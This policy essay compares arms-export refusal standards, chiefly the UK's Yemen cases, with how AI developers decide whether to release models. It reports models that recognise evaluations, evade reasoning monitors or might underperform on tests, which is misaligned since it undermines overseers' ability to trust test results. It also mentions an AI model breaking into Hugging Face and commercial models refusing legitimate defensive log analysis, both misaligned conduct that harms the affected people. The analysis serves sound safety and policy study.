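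The drafting history counts against the threshold reading, because some states asked for a plain threshold and did not get it. Casey-Maslen and colleagues add that if only the level of risk mattered, the treaty would not need to mention a contribution to peace and security. But they accept that the text is ambiguous enough for the threshold reading to become authoritative in time, if enough states keep to it.

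Officials who use a threshold must also decide whether to apply it to each harm separately or to all of them together. Article 7(3) refers to an overriding risk of "any" of the negative consequences, which suggests assessing each harm separately. Four harms with a residual probability of 8% each would then all fall below a 10% threshold, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%.

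Under the **balancing reading**, officials refuse a transfer if the expected harm is greater than the benefit. This fits the ordinary meaning of "overriding", which the Oxford English Dictionary defines as "more important than any other considerations". The French and Spanish texts use *prépondérant* and *preponderante*, which have a similar sense. Casey-Maslen and colleagues describe the kind of case supporters have in mind, such as arming people to defend themselves against genocide. Their army might well commit a war crime at some point, but refusing them weapons could be much worse.

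Dividing both sides of the balancing formula by *H* gives the condition for refusal as *p*(1 − *m*) > *B*/*H*, so the acceptable probability changes from case to case, unlike a fixed threshold. For the armoured vehicles, it is 15%. If the possible harm were twice as large, the acceptable probability would fall to 7.5% and officials would have to refuse. If the benefit were as large as the harm, no probability would be high enough for a refusal.

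Critics fear this last result. Andrew Clapham, one of the commentary's editors, has warned that such reasoning is close to the view that the end justifies the means, which conflicts with the theory and practice of human rights. The villagers whom the ministry might drive from their homes are also unlikely to benefit from a better-guarded border.

**The mitigation reading.** The Harvard clinic suggests instead that a risk is overriding if mitigating measures cannot substantially reduce or eliminate it. Officials would then refuse a transfer if *m* is below some required reduction. The clinic gives no number for that reduction, and the table uses one half only as an illustration.

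Taken alone, this rule has odd results because it ignores the size of the initial risk. An export would fail if conditions cut its risk by 40%, from 2% to 1.2%, but pass if they cut it by half, from 90% to 45%. The clinic avoids the second result by adding that it is hard to imagine measures that would successfully mitigate a clear or substantial risk of serious human rights violations once a government has found one, so in practice the clinic's reading comes close to a low threshold.

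The clinic also thinks an export cannot both pose a clear risk of serious violations and contribute to peace and security. That seems too strong, because people resisting a genocide may need weapons even if some of their soldiers are likely to abuse them.

Under the balancing reading, the approval of the armoured vehicles depends on uncertain estimates of harm and benefit. Without conditions, the expected harm of 20 exceeds the expected benefit of 15, so officials must refuse. If inspections remove only a fifth of the risk, the expected harm is still 16 and officials should have refused. If there is only a 70% chance that the vehicles will make the border safer, the expected benefit falls to 10.5, below the expected harm of 12 with conditions. A government that wants the sale has an incentive to be optimistic about both estimates.

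### Refusal standards in national law

The EU and UK criteria on human rights and the laws of war require refusal if there is a "clear risk" that someone "might" use the items for serious violations. Officials must therefore refuse if misuse is a clear possibility, even if they don't expect it, and a 12% chance could qualify. Governments across the EU told the working group that they treat "overriding risk" as broadly the same as "clear risk", so the treaty's apparently weaker wording may make little difference to them.

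Even this standard does not always stop a sale. The UK continued to supply parts to the international F-35 fighter programme in 2024 despite finding a clear risk of misuse by Israel.

The United States briefly used a standard like Switzerland's. The Biden administration's arms transfer policy of February 2023 ruled out a transfer if officials thought it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or other serious violations of international law. The Trump administration rescinded the policy in April 2025, which did not need a vote in Congress because the policy was a presidential memorandum.

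| Standard | Where it has applied | Must officials refuse at a residual risk of 12%? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | At least one ATT member | Probably |
| Clear risk | EU and UK | Quite possibly, but the criteria give no figure |
| Substantial risk | New Zealand's reading of the treaty | Quite possibly, but its declaration gives no figure |
| More likely than not | Swiss and Liechtenstein readings; US policy from 2023 to 2025 | No |
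| Overriding risk, read as balancing | The literal wording of the treaty | Only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit |

### The wording of AI developers' release tests

AI developers use similar language when they decide whether to release a model. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, they have to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough.

Google DeepMind's framework relies on a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an "acceptable" level. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic likewise promised safeguards that would keep risks below "acceptable" levels. Both standards fit the threshold reading but give no value for *t*. Anthropic's more specific test for misuse was whether its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts to get round them, which is closer to the mitigation reading.

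OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This also resembles the mitigation reading, because the decision depends on what the safeguards achieve. But "sufficiently" implies a threshold for acceptable risk, and the framework doesn't give one, although OpenAI's definition of severe harm does set a lower limit on *H*.

The choice of reading matters for Astra. Its failure rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests was almost four fifths lower than its predecessor's, so it would pass a rule that only required failures to be halved. Under a threshold rule, the decision would depend on the failures that remain, how many people will try to jailbreak Astra, and how much more damage it could do than its predecessor when an attempt succeeds.

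Meta's February 2025 framework combined two readings. The company said it would consider benefits as well as risks, which is balancing, but it also barred the release of high-risk models, however useful they were. Benefits could therefore influence a decision only if the model's risk was below that level, much as Article 7 applies only to exports that Article 6 has not already prohibited.

None of the arms standards would suit AI developers without changes. Under a "more likely than not" rule, a company could release a model with a 40% chance of causing an epidemic. The threshold reading would require a separate threshold for each kind of harm, far lower for an epidemic than for a wave of fraud. Balancing adjusts for the size of the harm automatically, but *B* may be enormous because a general-purpose model has so many uses, and the company that estimates *B* also earns revenue from the model.

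### Would a written refusal rule help?

Article 7(3) does make refusal mandatory after a particular finding, which many company policies do not. A developer that adopted this form would have to write down which harm it was worried about, how much risk remained after safeguards, and what result would have stopped the release. Executives could still approve a dangerous model a week before launch, but they would have to break or rewrite a published rule, and their staff and the public could see that they had.

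The Astra release shows what can happen without such a rule. OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical safeguards only once it had a model that might need them, and by then it had a strong commercial reason to find a standard that Astra could meet. The standard may have been good, but nobody outside the company could have known beforehand which test result would block the release.

Sceptics can reply that "overriding" is undefined and so does not settle whether a licence should be granted. Four officials could assess the same armoured vehicles using the same figures and all say they were applying Article 7(3), yet two would refuse the licence and two would approve it. More than a decade after the treaty entered into force, its members still have no agreed reading. A developer that replaced "acceptable risk" with "overriding risk" would adopt a legal-sounding phrase and could keep making the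 same decisions.

The sceptics are right that "overriding" is undefined, but a developer can define it for its own decisions. New Zealand stated its interpretation in one sentence, without waiting for other governments to agree. An AI company could do the same by publishing the maximum residual risk it will accept for each harm, whether benefits can ever justify exceeding that limit, and how far it will assume untested safeguards reduce the risk.

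Even then, the company could manipulate its estimates. An official with a 10% threshold who wants to approve the armoured vehicles only has to claim that conditions will remove 51% of the risk instead of 40%. But this is harder to hide than choosing a convenient reading after the results are in, because the official has made a specific prediction about the inspections. Others can ask what evidence supports it and later check whether it came true.

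## What counts as evidence of future misuse

A government needs some idea of how likely misuse is, whichever reading of "overriding risk" it adopts. The armoured vehicles example used an assumed 20% chance. In practice, officials collect evidence about the buyer and argue over what it shows, and they seldom write down a number.

### What licensing officers look at

British officials consult the EU's User's Guide, a handbook on applying the Common Position. Two High Court judges, Burnett and Haddon-Cave (2017), set out the guide's advice on the laws of war in a ruling on arms for Saudi Arabia. Under the guide, officials should examine the buyer's past and present record, the intentions it has expressed in formal commitments, and its capacity to use the equipment lawfully and keep hold of it. It also lists 21 questions, such as whether the country trains its soldiers in the laws of war and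 whether its courts could convict those who break them.

For the 200 armoured vehicles, the ministry's record would show that it had driven villagers from their homes. Its end-user certificate would count as a commitment, and officials would ask whether a court had ever convicted one of its commanders.

The evidence comes from embassies, intelligence agencies, UN investigators and human rights groups, which tend to know different things. In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019), appeal judges Etherton, Irwin and Singh observed that NGOs and the UN often establish what happened, while a government's secret information may help explain why. Both kinds of information matter because the damage from an air strike can't show what the commander expected. A strike that kills civilians may be lawful if the commander took all feasible precautions and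 did not expect civilian harm that was excessive for the military gain.

The guide also says that isolated violations may not justify a refusal by themselves, but that a pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause serious concern. Britain spent eight years in dispute over how to distinguish isolated violations from a pattern.

### Arms for the war in Yemen

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen at the request of Yemen's president. Britain was supplying Saudi Arabia with combat aircraft and munitions, so British officials had to apply the "clear risk" test to these sales.

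The Ministry of Defence recorded alleged violations in a database called the Tracker, which listed 114 incidents by January 2016. The ministry thought the coalition had probably caused over a third of them, and it could not identify a legitimate military target for most of the strikes. The following month Edward Bell, who ran the export licensing office, told the business secretary that his "gut" said Britain should suspend sales, because officials knew too little about Saudi operations. The Foreign Office saw a risk but did not consider it clear. The business secretary called the decision finely balanced, kept licensing sales and asked for weekly reports.

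Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British campaign group, had already sought judicial review. In judicial review, judges decide only whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether they would have licensed the arms themselves. Here that mostly meant deciding whether a rational minister could have reached the decision the way this one did.

Burnett and Haddon-Cave dismissed the claim in July 2017. They reasoned that the policy concerns future risk, and that past conduct is only one indicator of it. They held that the government did not have to decide whether each past strike had broken the law, which would be very hard for a country outside the coalition to judge. They also gave less weight to NGO reports, partly because NGOs often had not investigated inside Yemen. Amnesty International, however, made seven research trips there between February 2015 and May 2018. Critics writing in Political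 Quarterly blamed the result on a flexible reading of risk, reliance on secret information and the court's deference to ministers.

The Court of Appeal reversed the 2017 ruling in June 2019. The first version of the Tracker had a column asking whether each incident breached the laws of war, but officials never entered an assessment there and removed the column in about July 2016. The judges in 2017 accepted the ministry's explanation that it had found the question impossible to answer. The Court of Appeal noted that no document recorded the decision or the reasons for it. A minister had told Parliament that the government had assessed that there had been no breach. He later corrected this to the much weaker statement that the government had been unable to assess that there had been a breach.

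Etherton and colleagues held that the government had to ask whether there was a pattern of past violations, even if it could not reach a conclusion about every incident: "At least the attempt had to be made." Their main reason was that violations continuing despite Saudi promises and British training would be a major consideration in judging future risk, and a government that never assessed violations couldn't know whether they were continuing.

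CAAT had supported this argument in court with a chronology. Britain trained Saudi forces in targeting in 2015 and 2016. In August 2016 a coalition strike hit a hospital at Abs, killing 19 people, and in October two bombs hit a funeral in the capital, killing 132 by the UN's count. The judges did not find that these strikes broke the law, and they accepted that past violations would not settle the question of future risk. They sent the decision back to the minister. According to CAAT, the government could not issue new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen until it had properly reconsidered the decision.

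### The decision of 2020 and the second case

The government's new method did assess past incidents, with a military lawyer, an airman and a third specialist examining each one. Of the 486 incidents on the Tracker in October 2019, the ministry considered 331 credible, meaning they had probably happened. The panel then sorted the credible incidents into possible breaches, unlikely breaches and cases with too little information to judge. When officials assessed future risk, they treated every possible breach as an established one.

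On 7 July 2020 the trade secretary, Liz Truss, told Parliament that the possible violations had occurred at different times, in different circumstances and for different reasons. Licensing resumed after she concluded that they were isolated incidents, that Saudi Arabia intended to comply with the law and was able to, and that there was no clear risk.

CAAT sued again, and Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights organisation, joined the case. CAAT (2023) argued that the minister now accepted that Saudi Arabia had broken the law in a "small number" of incidents, yet denied that it might happen again. In June 2023 the High Court dismissed the claim on every ground. In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, judges Popplewell and Henshaw (2023) gave great weight to the government's expertise and to information that CAAT could not see. They also pointed to the trend in incidents of concern, which fell from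 75 in 2015 to 9 in 2019 in Mwatana's own table. Two weeks later, in *Notices to exporters 2023/10* (2023), the government confirmed that officials would keep using the revised method for Saudi applications.

### Where the assessments were weak

The government's win in the second case showed that its conclusion was rational but not that it was correct, and the judgments reveal several weaknesses.

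The most basic failure was that officials made no findings on past conduct before 2019. They made repeated forecasts without a record of how the earlier ones had turned out. CAAT later argued that breaches after the first decision proved it had been too optimistic. Popplewell and Henshaw rejected this as hindsight, and they were right about a single forecast, because something with a 10% chance sometimes happens. But over many forecasts, the outcomes are the best check on whether officials tend to underestimate the risk.

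Under the new method, officials had too little information to judge about half the credible allegations against Saudi Arabia. Among the rest, they found more than four unlikely breaches for every possible one, so fewer than 10 of every 100 allegations counted as possible breaches. If the unjudged allegations resembled the judged ones, they would include nearly as many possible breaches.

The incidents that officials could not judge may well have been worse than those they could. Officials relied heavily on reports by the coalition's own investigators, and without such a report they usually lacked the information to judge an incident. An incident could therefore go uncounted because the coalition had not reported on it. Popplewell and Henshaw thought the government could reasonably avoid questioning Saudi Arabia about every case, since this might damage relations for little benefit. They added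 that officials had also looked for patterns among the unjudged incidents.

Whether officials see a pattern depends on how they describe the incidents. The coalition's investigators found that its forces had not followed their own rules of engagement in strikes on a funeral in October 2016, a wedding in April 2018 and a bus in August 2018. These targets have little in common, but CAAT's barrister argued that the failure to follow the rules was the pattern. The judges considered that category too broad to help much in assessing future risk. Their objection has some merit, because most unlawful strikes probably break some rule of engagement. But the training was meant to get forces to follow such rules, so three failures in two years are evidence about whether it was working.

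In 2021 a ministry panel re-examined the possible breaches and found no meaningful pattern, because the missions and weapons varied so much. The head of the Foreign Office's licensing team objected that part of the reasoning seemed circular, as if officials expecting something meant it could not be a pattern. The ministry answered that air strikes in such a war naturally raise the same legal questions, and the court accepted this.

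Before 2019, the UK government had no findings to test Saudi assurances against, and the assurances carried more weight than they should have. By 2020 it had better evidence, including changes Saudi Arabia made to its procedures after the funeral and bus strikes. The court also considered the assurances genuine, partly because the Saudi government knew it was under international scrutiny.

The government's advisers had called the number of possible breaches normal for such a conflict. Mwatana's barrister replied that, if so, more were likely. If one strike in 5,000 is a serious violation, the chance of at least one in another 10,000 strikes is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%. The government accepted that a single incident could be a serious violation, so on a literal reading Britain could hardly arm any country fighting a long air war. The judges avoided this result by asking whether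 past breaches revealed an uncorrected weakness in the Saudi system. This test is workable, but exporters can satisfy it much more easily.

### How developers test a model

AI developers have no such record for most of their users, so they mainly test the model itself. The cheapest method is a capability test, a fixed set of scored tasks. In biology, a model might have to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. In cybersecurity, it might attempt "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which it breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These tests are easy to repeat, but most substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones.

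In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get round a model's safeguards or use it to plan something harmful. This is less predictable than a fixed test because the specialists can follow up a surprising answer. But if ten experts find no way through in a fortnight, that shows only that those ten didn't find one in that time.

Open-weight models need a further test because anyone who downloads them can retrain them. OpenAI ran one in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who had good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

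The researchers first rewarded the model for answering requests it would normally refuse. This brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging the model's general abilities. They then trained it on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and on procedures in which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag puzzles.

Testing only the released version of a model is not enough. On one set of long written biology questions, the model OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, while a retrained version beat the human experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

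Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It also scored lower than o3 in cybersecurity. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points more than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

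According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI published the weights. The comparison with rivals was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they could try only the methods of 2025, and people can still download the model and retrain it with later ones.

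### A trial with 153 novices

A model's high scores on biology tests do not show that a beginner using it could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

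The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in a real laboratory, without instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
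|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, and the difference in growing cells fell just short of significance. Still, participants with models tended to get further, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

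The result is some evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into capable virologists. It isn't strong evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Even if the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. A determined group might also have more than eight weeks and someone with laboratory training. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the trial, so a developer could not rely on the trial's result to justify releasing one of them.

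### When a model recognises the test

Tests are less informative if the model notices them and behaves differently as a result. In November 2026, OpenAI published a system card describing how it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026).

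A model that suspects it is being tested could distort the evidence in two ways. It might refuse a harmful request, which would make its refusal rate look better than it would be with real users. It might also do less than its best on a capability test. Retraining of the kind Wallace and colleagues used partly protects against the second problem, because it rewards the model for succeeding, but it does little about the first. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use and, if the model is still on their own computers, check the results against what happens after release.

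Signs that a model knows it is being tested make its good behaviour harder to interpret, even though they do not prove that it changed its behaviour. In the Yemen case, the judges took Saudi Arabia's awareness of scrutiny as a reason to trust it, which made sense as long as the scrutiny would last through the war. A model's good conduct in a test is less reassuring if the model can tell when the test is over.

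### What each kind of evidence leaves out

A licensing official can study how a buyer used its last arms shipment but cannot test how it will act in the next war. An AI developer can test a model repeatedly, but testing can't show who will use it. If *A* people attempt a serious attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the expected number of extra successes is *A*(*s*₁ − *s*₀). Tests can help estimate *s*₀ and *s*₁, but not *A*.

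Trials with novices help developers estimate an attacker's chance of success without the model (*s*₀) and with it (*s*₁). Suppose the model raises that chance from 1% to 1.4%. The expected number of extra successes is 0.4 if there are 100 attackers and 4 if there are 1,000. A tenfold change in the number of attackers (*A*) therefore matters as much as a tenfold change in the model's effect, and laboratory work can't establish that number. To estimate it, developers need the kind of evidence that licensing officials use, such as police records, intelligence and reports of past attempts.

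### Who has to prove what

Formally, an arms exporter must ask for permission, but in practice British officials refuse only if the evidence shows a clear risk. The judges Popplewell and Henshaw held that a clear risk must be concrete and supported by evidence, so incidents that officials cannot assess do not count towards it.

Angus McCullough, a lawyer whom the court allowed to see the secret evidence on the campaigners' behalf, argued instead that officials should class an allegation as a possible breach if they could not tell whether it was credible. The judges replied that such cases were no use in predicting the future. That is fair when the information needed to judge an allegation does not exist, but when the buyer has that information and has not provided it, failing to count the allegation as a possible breach rewards the buyer for withholding it.

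AI developers have sometimes accepted the burden of proving that a model is safe, as OpenAI did when it first tightened its controls on Astra and as Google DeepMind does with its safety cases. But the company also judges whether it has met that burden. Outsiders who disagree must usually argue without seeing the full results, much as CAAT did.

The rule about who must prove what can decide whether a model is released. In Hong and colleagues' results for the core tasks, the difference was not significant, so critics would fail if they had to prove that the models help novices. But the results are also compatible with an increase of up to 2.62 times, so the developer would fail if it had to show that the models do not double a novice's chance of success.

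If developers had to prove that a model gives no help at all, they could release almost nothing, because no trial can exclude a very small effect. They can instead state in advance how large an effect they must rule out. That limit should be stricter for open weights, which nobody can recall, than for API access.

### A record of past misuse

A developer that wants evidence comparable to a buyer's record could start with the four questions the Ministry of Defence used to organise its revised Tracker.

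| Question on the Tracker | What a developer would record |
|---|---|
| What allegedly happened? | The request or attack, the date, the model version and the safeguards in force |
| What do we know? | Logs, outside reports, evidence from victims or police, and what is missing |
| Did it happen, and who was responsible? | Whether the user really got the help, and which account or customer was involved |
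| Was the law breached? | Whether this was serious misuse, and how much the model added to what the user could do anyway |

Officials left the last question unanswered for years, and a company would be tempted to do the same because the answers could count against its next release. The record should also include unresolved cases and state how many there are. It should include reports of bypassed safeguards, such as the 2026 report on Claude Fable 5, even if nobody has yet done harm.

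Staff would then need to group the incidents by cause. Suppose three users in different countries get help with malicious software, one by posing as a student, one as a company's security tester and one as a novelist. Together, these incidents suggest that the model accepts a claimed purpose too easily, a pattern staff could miss if they judged each one separately. If the developer fixes the weakness, staff can use later entries to check whether the fix worked. British officials had no such check on their training in Saudi Arabia.

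One drawback of such a record is that the developer must log what people ask, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. It must also count ordinary use, because 50 incidents among a million requests is a much higher rate than 50 among a billion. And one company's record will miss what a banned user does after moving to a competitor.

A developer that releases a model's weights has no logs of how others use it. It would depend on victims, police and researchers to report misuse and identify the model involved, which the attacker may have altered beyond recognition. A year without reports would therefore be very little evidence that an open-weight model was not being misused, though it would be fairly good evidence for a carefully monitored API.

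## Whether refusal helps when others will supply the same thing

Suppose officials refuse to license the 200 armoured vehicles, and another country sells the interior ministry similar ones the next year. The villagers would be hardly any safer, and the first manufacturer would have lost an order.

Exporters have long argued that an oppressive government will get its weapons from somewhere, so one country's sale makes no moral difference. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*. Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, has made a similar case. According to Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023), the Trump administration used the argument in 2019, after lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

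### What a refusal can still achieve

Changing supplier is often slow and expensive. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) points out that factories worldwide make small arms, but very few countries make advanced fighter aircraft. Armoured vehicles probably fall in between. A new fleet needs its own spare parts, mechanics and training, and may not work with equipment the buyer already has. If the buyer falls out with its old supplier, it may also lose the parts that keep its older vehicles running. A rival supplier may not offer the same loans or military aid. CAAT's *They say* similarly argues that Saudi Arabia could not easily replace British weapons.

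A refusal can therefore delay a purchase, raise its price or leave the buyer with something worse. Whether that reduces the harm depends on the conditions a rival supplier sets as well as how quickly it delivers. In the earlier example, the expected harm from the vehicles was 20 without conditions and 12 with inspections and delivery in batches. Suppose that harm is spread evenly over ten years of service, and that after a refusal there is an 80% chance that a rival delivers equivalent vehicles a year later without conditions. The expected harm after a refusal is 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4, so refusing is worse than selling with conditions. If the chance of a rival sale is only 50%, the expected harm falls to 9 and refusing is better.

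The case for selling also depends on whether the conditions work. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will sell, inspections must remove more than 28% of the risk for selling to do less harm than refusing. British politicians made a similar argument during the war in Yemen, saying that Britain exchanged weapons for influence and used that influence more benignly than another supplier would. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* accepts that such a defence might work in principle, but argues that Britain did not plausibly use its influence in this way.

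The claim is also hard to reconcile with the inconsequence argument. As the Stimson Center observes, a supplier has leverage only if the buyer would find it hard to buy elsewhere. A government that expects its customer to switch suppliers easily should not expect the customer to take much notice of its advice.

Other arguments for refusing hold even if the buyer finds another supplier. A seller can still be complicit, just as a getaway driver is an accomplice even if the gang had a second driver waiting. Christensen also argues that arms sales can harm a regime's victims through what the sales express, and that a second seller adds to this harm even if its weapons only replace the first seller's.

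Neither Article 7 of the ATT nor the EU's eight criteria mention what rival suppliers would do. An EU official who finds a clear risk of repression must refuse even if a competitor is ready to sell. Without such a rule, if five exporters each assume that the other four would sell, all five will sell, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

### How EU states limit undercutting

EU governments have tried since 1998 to stop one member state from supplying what another has refused. The Council of the EU's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025) explains how they must report refusals and consult each other. If country A refuses to export armoured vehicles, it must enter the refusal in a shared online system without undue delay. The entry gives the destination, the end user, the stated use, the criteria behind the refusal and the facts A relied on.

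A manufacturer in country B then applies to sell the ministry similar vehicles. B must consult A, which has three weeks to reply or say that it needs longer. If A does neither, B can assume that A has no objection. B makes its own decision and tells the other members within a month.

The consultation duty applies only if the two deals are "essentially identical". Officials compare the technical specifications, quantities, customers and end users, but the guide gives no figures for how similar these must be. B might argue that 60 vehicles with lighter armour are a different deal. B also has no duty to consult or explain itself if A refused only because its national policy is stricter than the common rules.

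Seeing other countries' decisions has helped some officials defend their own refusals at home. But the system did not produce a common policy on Yemen. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden restricted sales to members of the Saudi-led coalition, while France and Spain kept supplying Saudi Arabia. Saferworld, a peacebuilding organisation, concluded that the Common Position fails under stress because national governments implement it poorly, even where its wording seems adequate. Euronews (2026) reported that governments often put industrial and strategic interests first because no EU authority can bind them.

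The system's success is hard to measure. If B sees A's refusal and quietly discourages its own manufacturer from applying, the system has worked, but there may be no consultation to count. The Council of the EU's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports acknowledges that companies also tend not to apply when they expect a refusal. In those cases, other governments may have no refusal to find in the database.

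The 2025 guide partly addresses this by letting governments voluntarily share, in real time, the licences they grant for agreed destinations of concern. The consultation rule did not change, and it does not bind suppliers outside the EU, although Norway has exchanged information with the EU since 2012. At best, the system makes undercutting slower and more embarrassing for participating governments.

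### Marginal risk

In AI, the argument about substitutes is mostly about marginal risk. The best-known version is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They asked analysts to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then estimate how much risk an open model adds. They found that there was not enough research at the time to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

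This comparison was a useful correction to studies that showed a model giving dangerous information but did not test whether a search engine gave it too. But when developers use the comparison repeatedly, they can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each of ten releases makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the release before it. Every developer can call its own contribution small, yet the attacker's chance has risen by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Developers can see that rise if they measure against a fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biology threshold, but not if they update the baseline with each rival release.

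Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction can even increase risk, because people who cannot get a supervised model may turn to foreign providers or unmonitored tools. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is good evidence that office workers get round bans, but much weaker evidence about attackers, who may need a capability that the unsupervised tools lack.

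### Who has to wait

A refusal may not delay everyone equally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when a developer keeps a capable model behind controlled access. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. So do defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software. Either group might build its own model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release, and adversaries can also steal weights.

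Adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ<sub>S</sub> a year and defenders at a rate of λ<sub>D</sub>. Each rate stays constant, so the average wait is 1/λ. Commey also discounts the future at a rate ρ, because access next year matters less than access today. If a group gets its substitute at time *T*, all its access from then on is worth *e*<sup>−ρ*T*</sup>/ρ in today's terms. Averaging over the possible waiting times gives the group's discounted access:

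*A* = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

This rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries a discounted access advantage exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. The table applies the formula to Commey's baseline, where ρ is 0.35.

| | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait, in years | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| Chance of having a substitute within a year | 61% | 50% |
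| Discounted years of access under restriction | 2.088 | 1.905 |
| Discounted years of access after immediate release | 2.857 | 2.857 |
| Gain from release | 0.769 | 0.952 |

On average, restriction gives the adversaries an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months. Defenders still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

Commey warns against publishing the weights just because defenders gain more from release, since adversaries gain too and may do more with what they gain. An attacker needs only one unpatched computer, while defenders have to write a patch, test it and get thousands of organisations to install it. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. After a year, release has still added more to the adversaries' expected capability than to the defenders' (0.677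 against 0.607).

The two rates also leave out opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not look for a substitute. Restricting the model stops most of them, while release gives them nearly all of its benefit. If the developer releases the weights and turns out to be wrong, it cannot recall them.

Commey includes these drawbacks and benefits in a fuller comparison of release policies, using illustrative values. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start and publish a safeguarded model later. Immediate release with safeguards ranks second, controlled access third and release with minimal restrictions last. The ranking changes with the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of values, controlled access was best in 18% and safeguarded open weights in 44%. When Commey widened the ranges, the shares were 32% and 33%.

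The model also rests on several assumptions:

- The chance of finding a substitute does not change over time.
- Adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently.
- A substitute is either adequate or useless.
- The developer keeps to the release policy it announces.
- Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from published weights.
- In the baseline, everyone can use published weights immediately.

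The assumption of independence looks doubtful for AI, because a rival's open-weight release gives defenders and adversaries a substitute on the same day. The more often that happens, the smaller the adversaries' advantage under restriction. The assumption of immediate use is doubtful too. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which many defenders don't have.

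Nobody has measured the two rates, but one incident shows how restrictions can slow defenders. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff there wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

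### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier, Commey reports. The lag had been six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The institute considered its evidence on longer attacks, which came from a handful of simulated networks, weaker than its results on 70 narrower tasks.

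These figures suggest that a developer who withholds weights often delays public access to a comparable model by months, and seldom by years. They do not measure how long a particular attacker must wait, because a criminal group might steal a model sooner or might lack the computers to run a published one.

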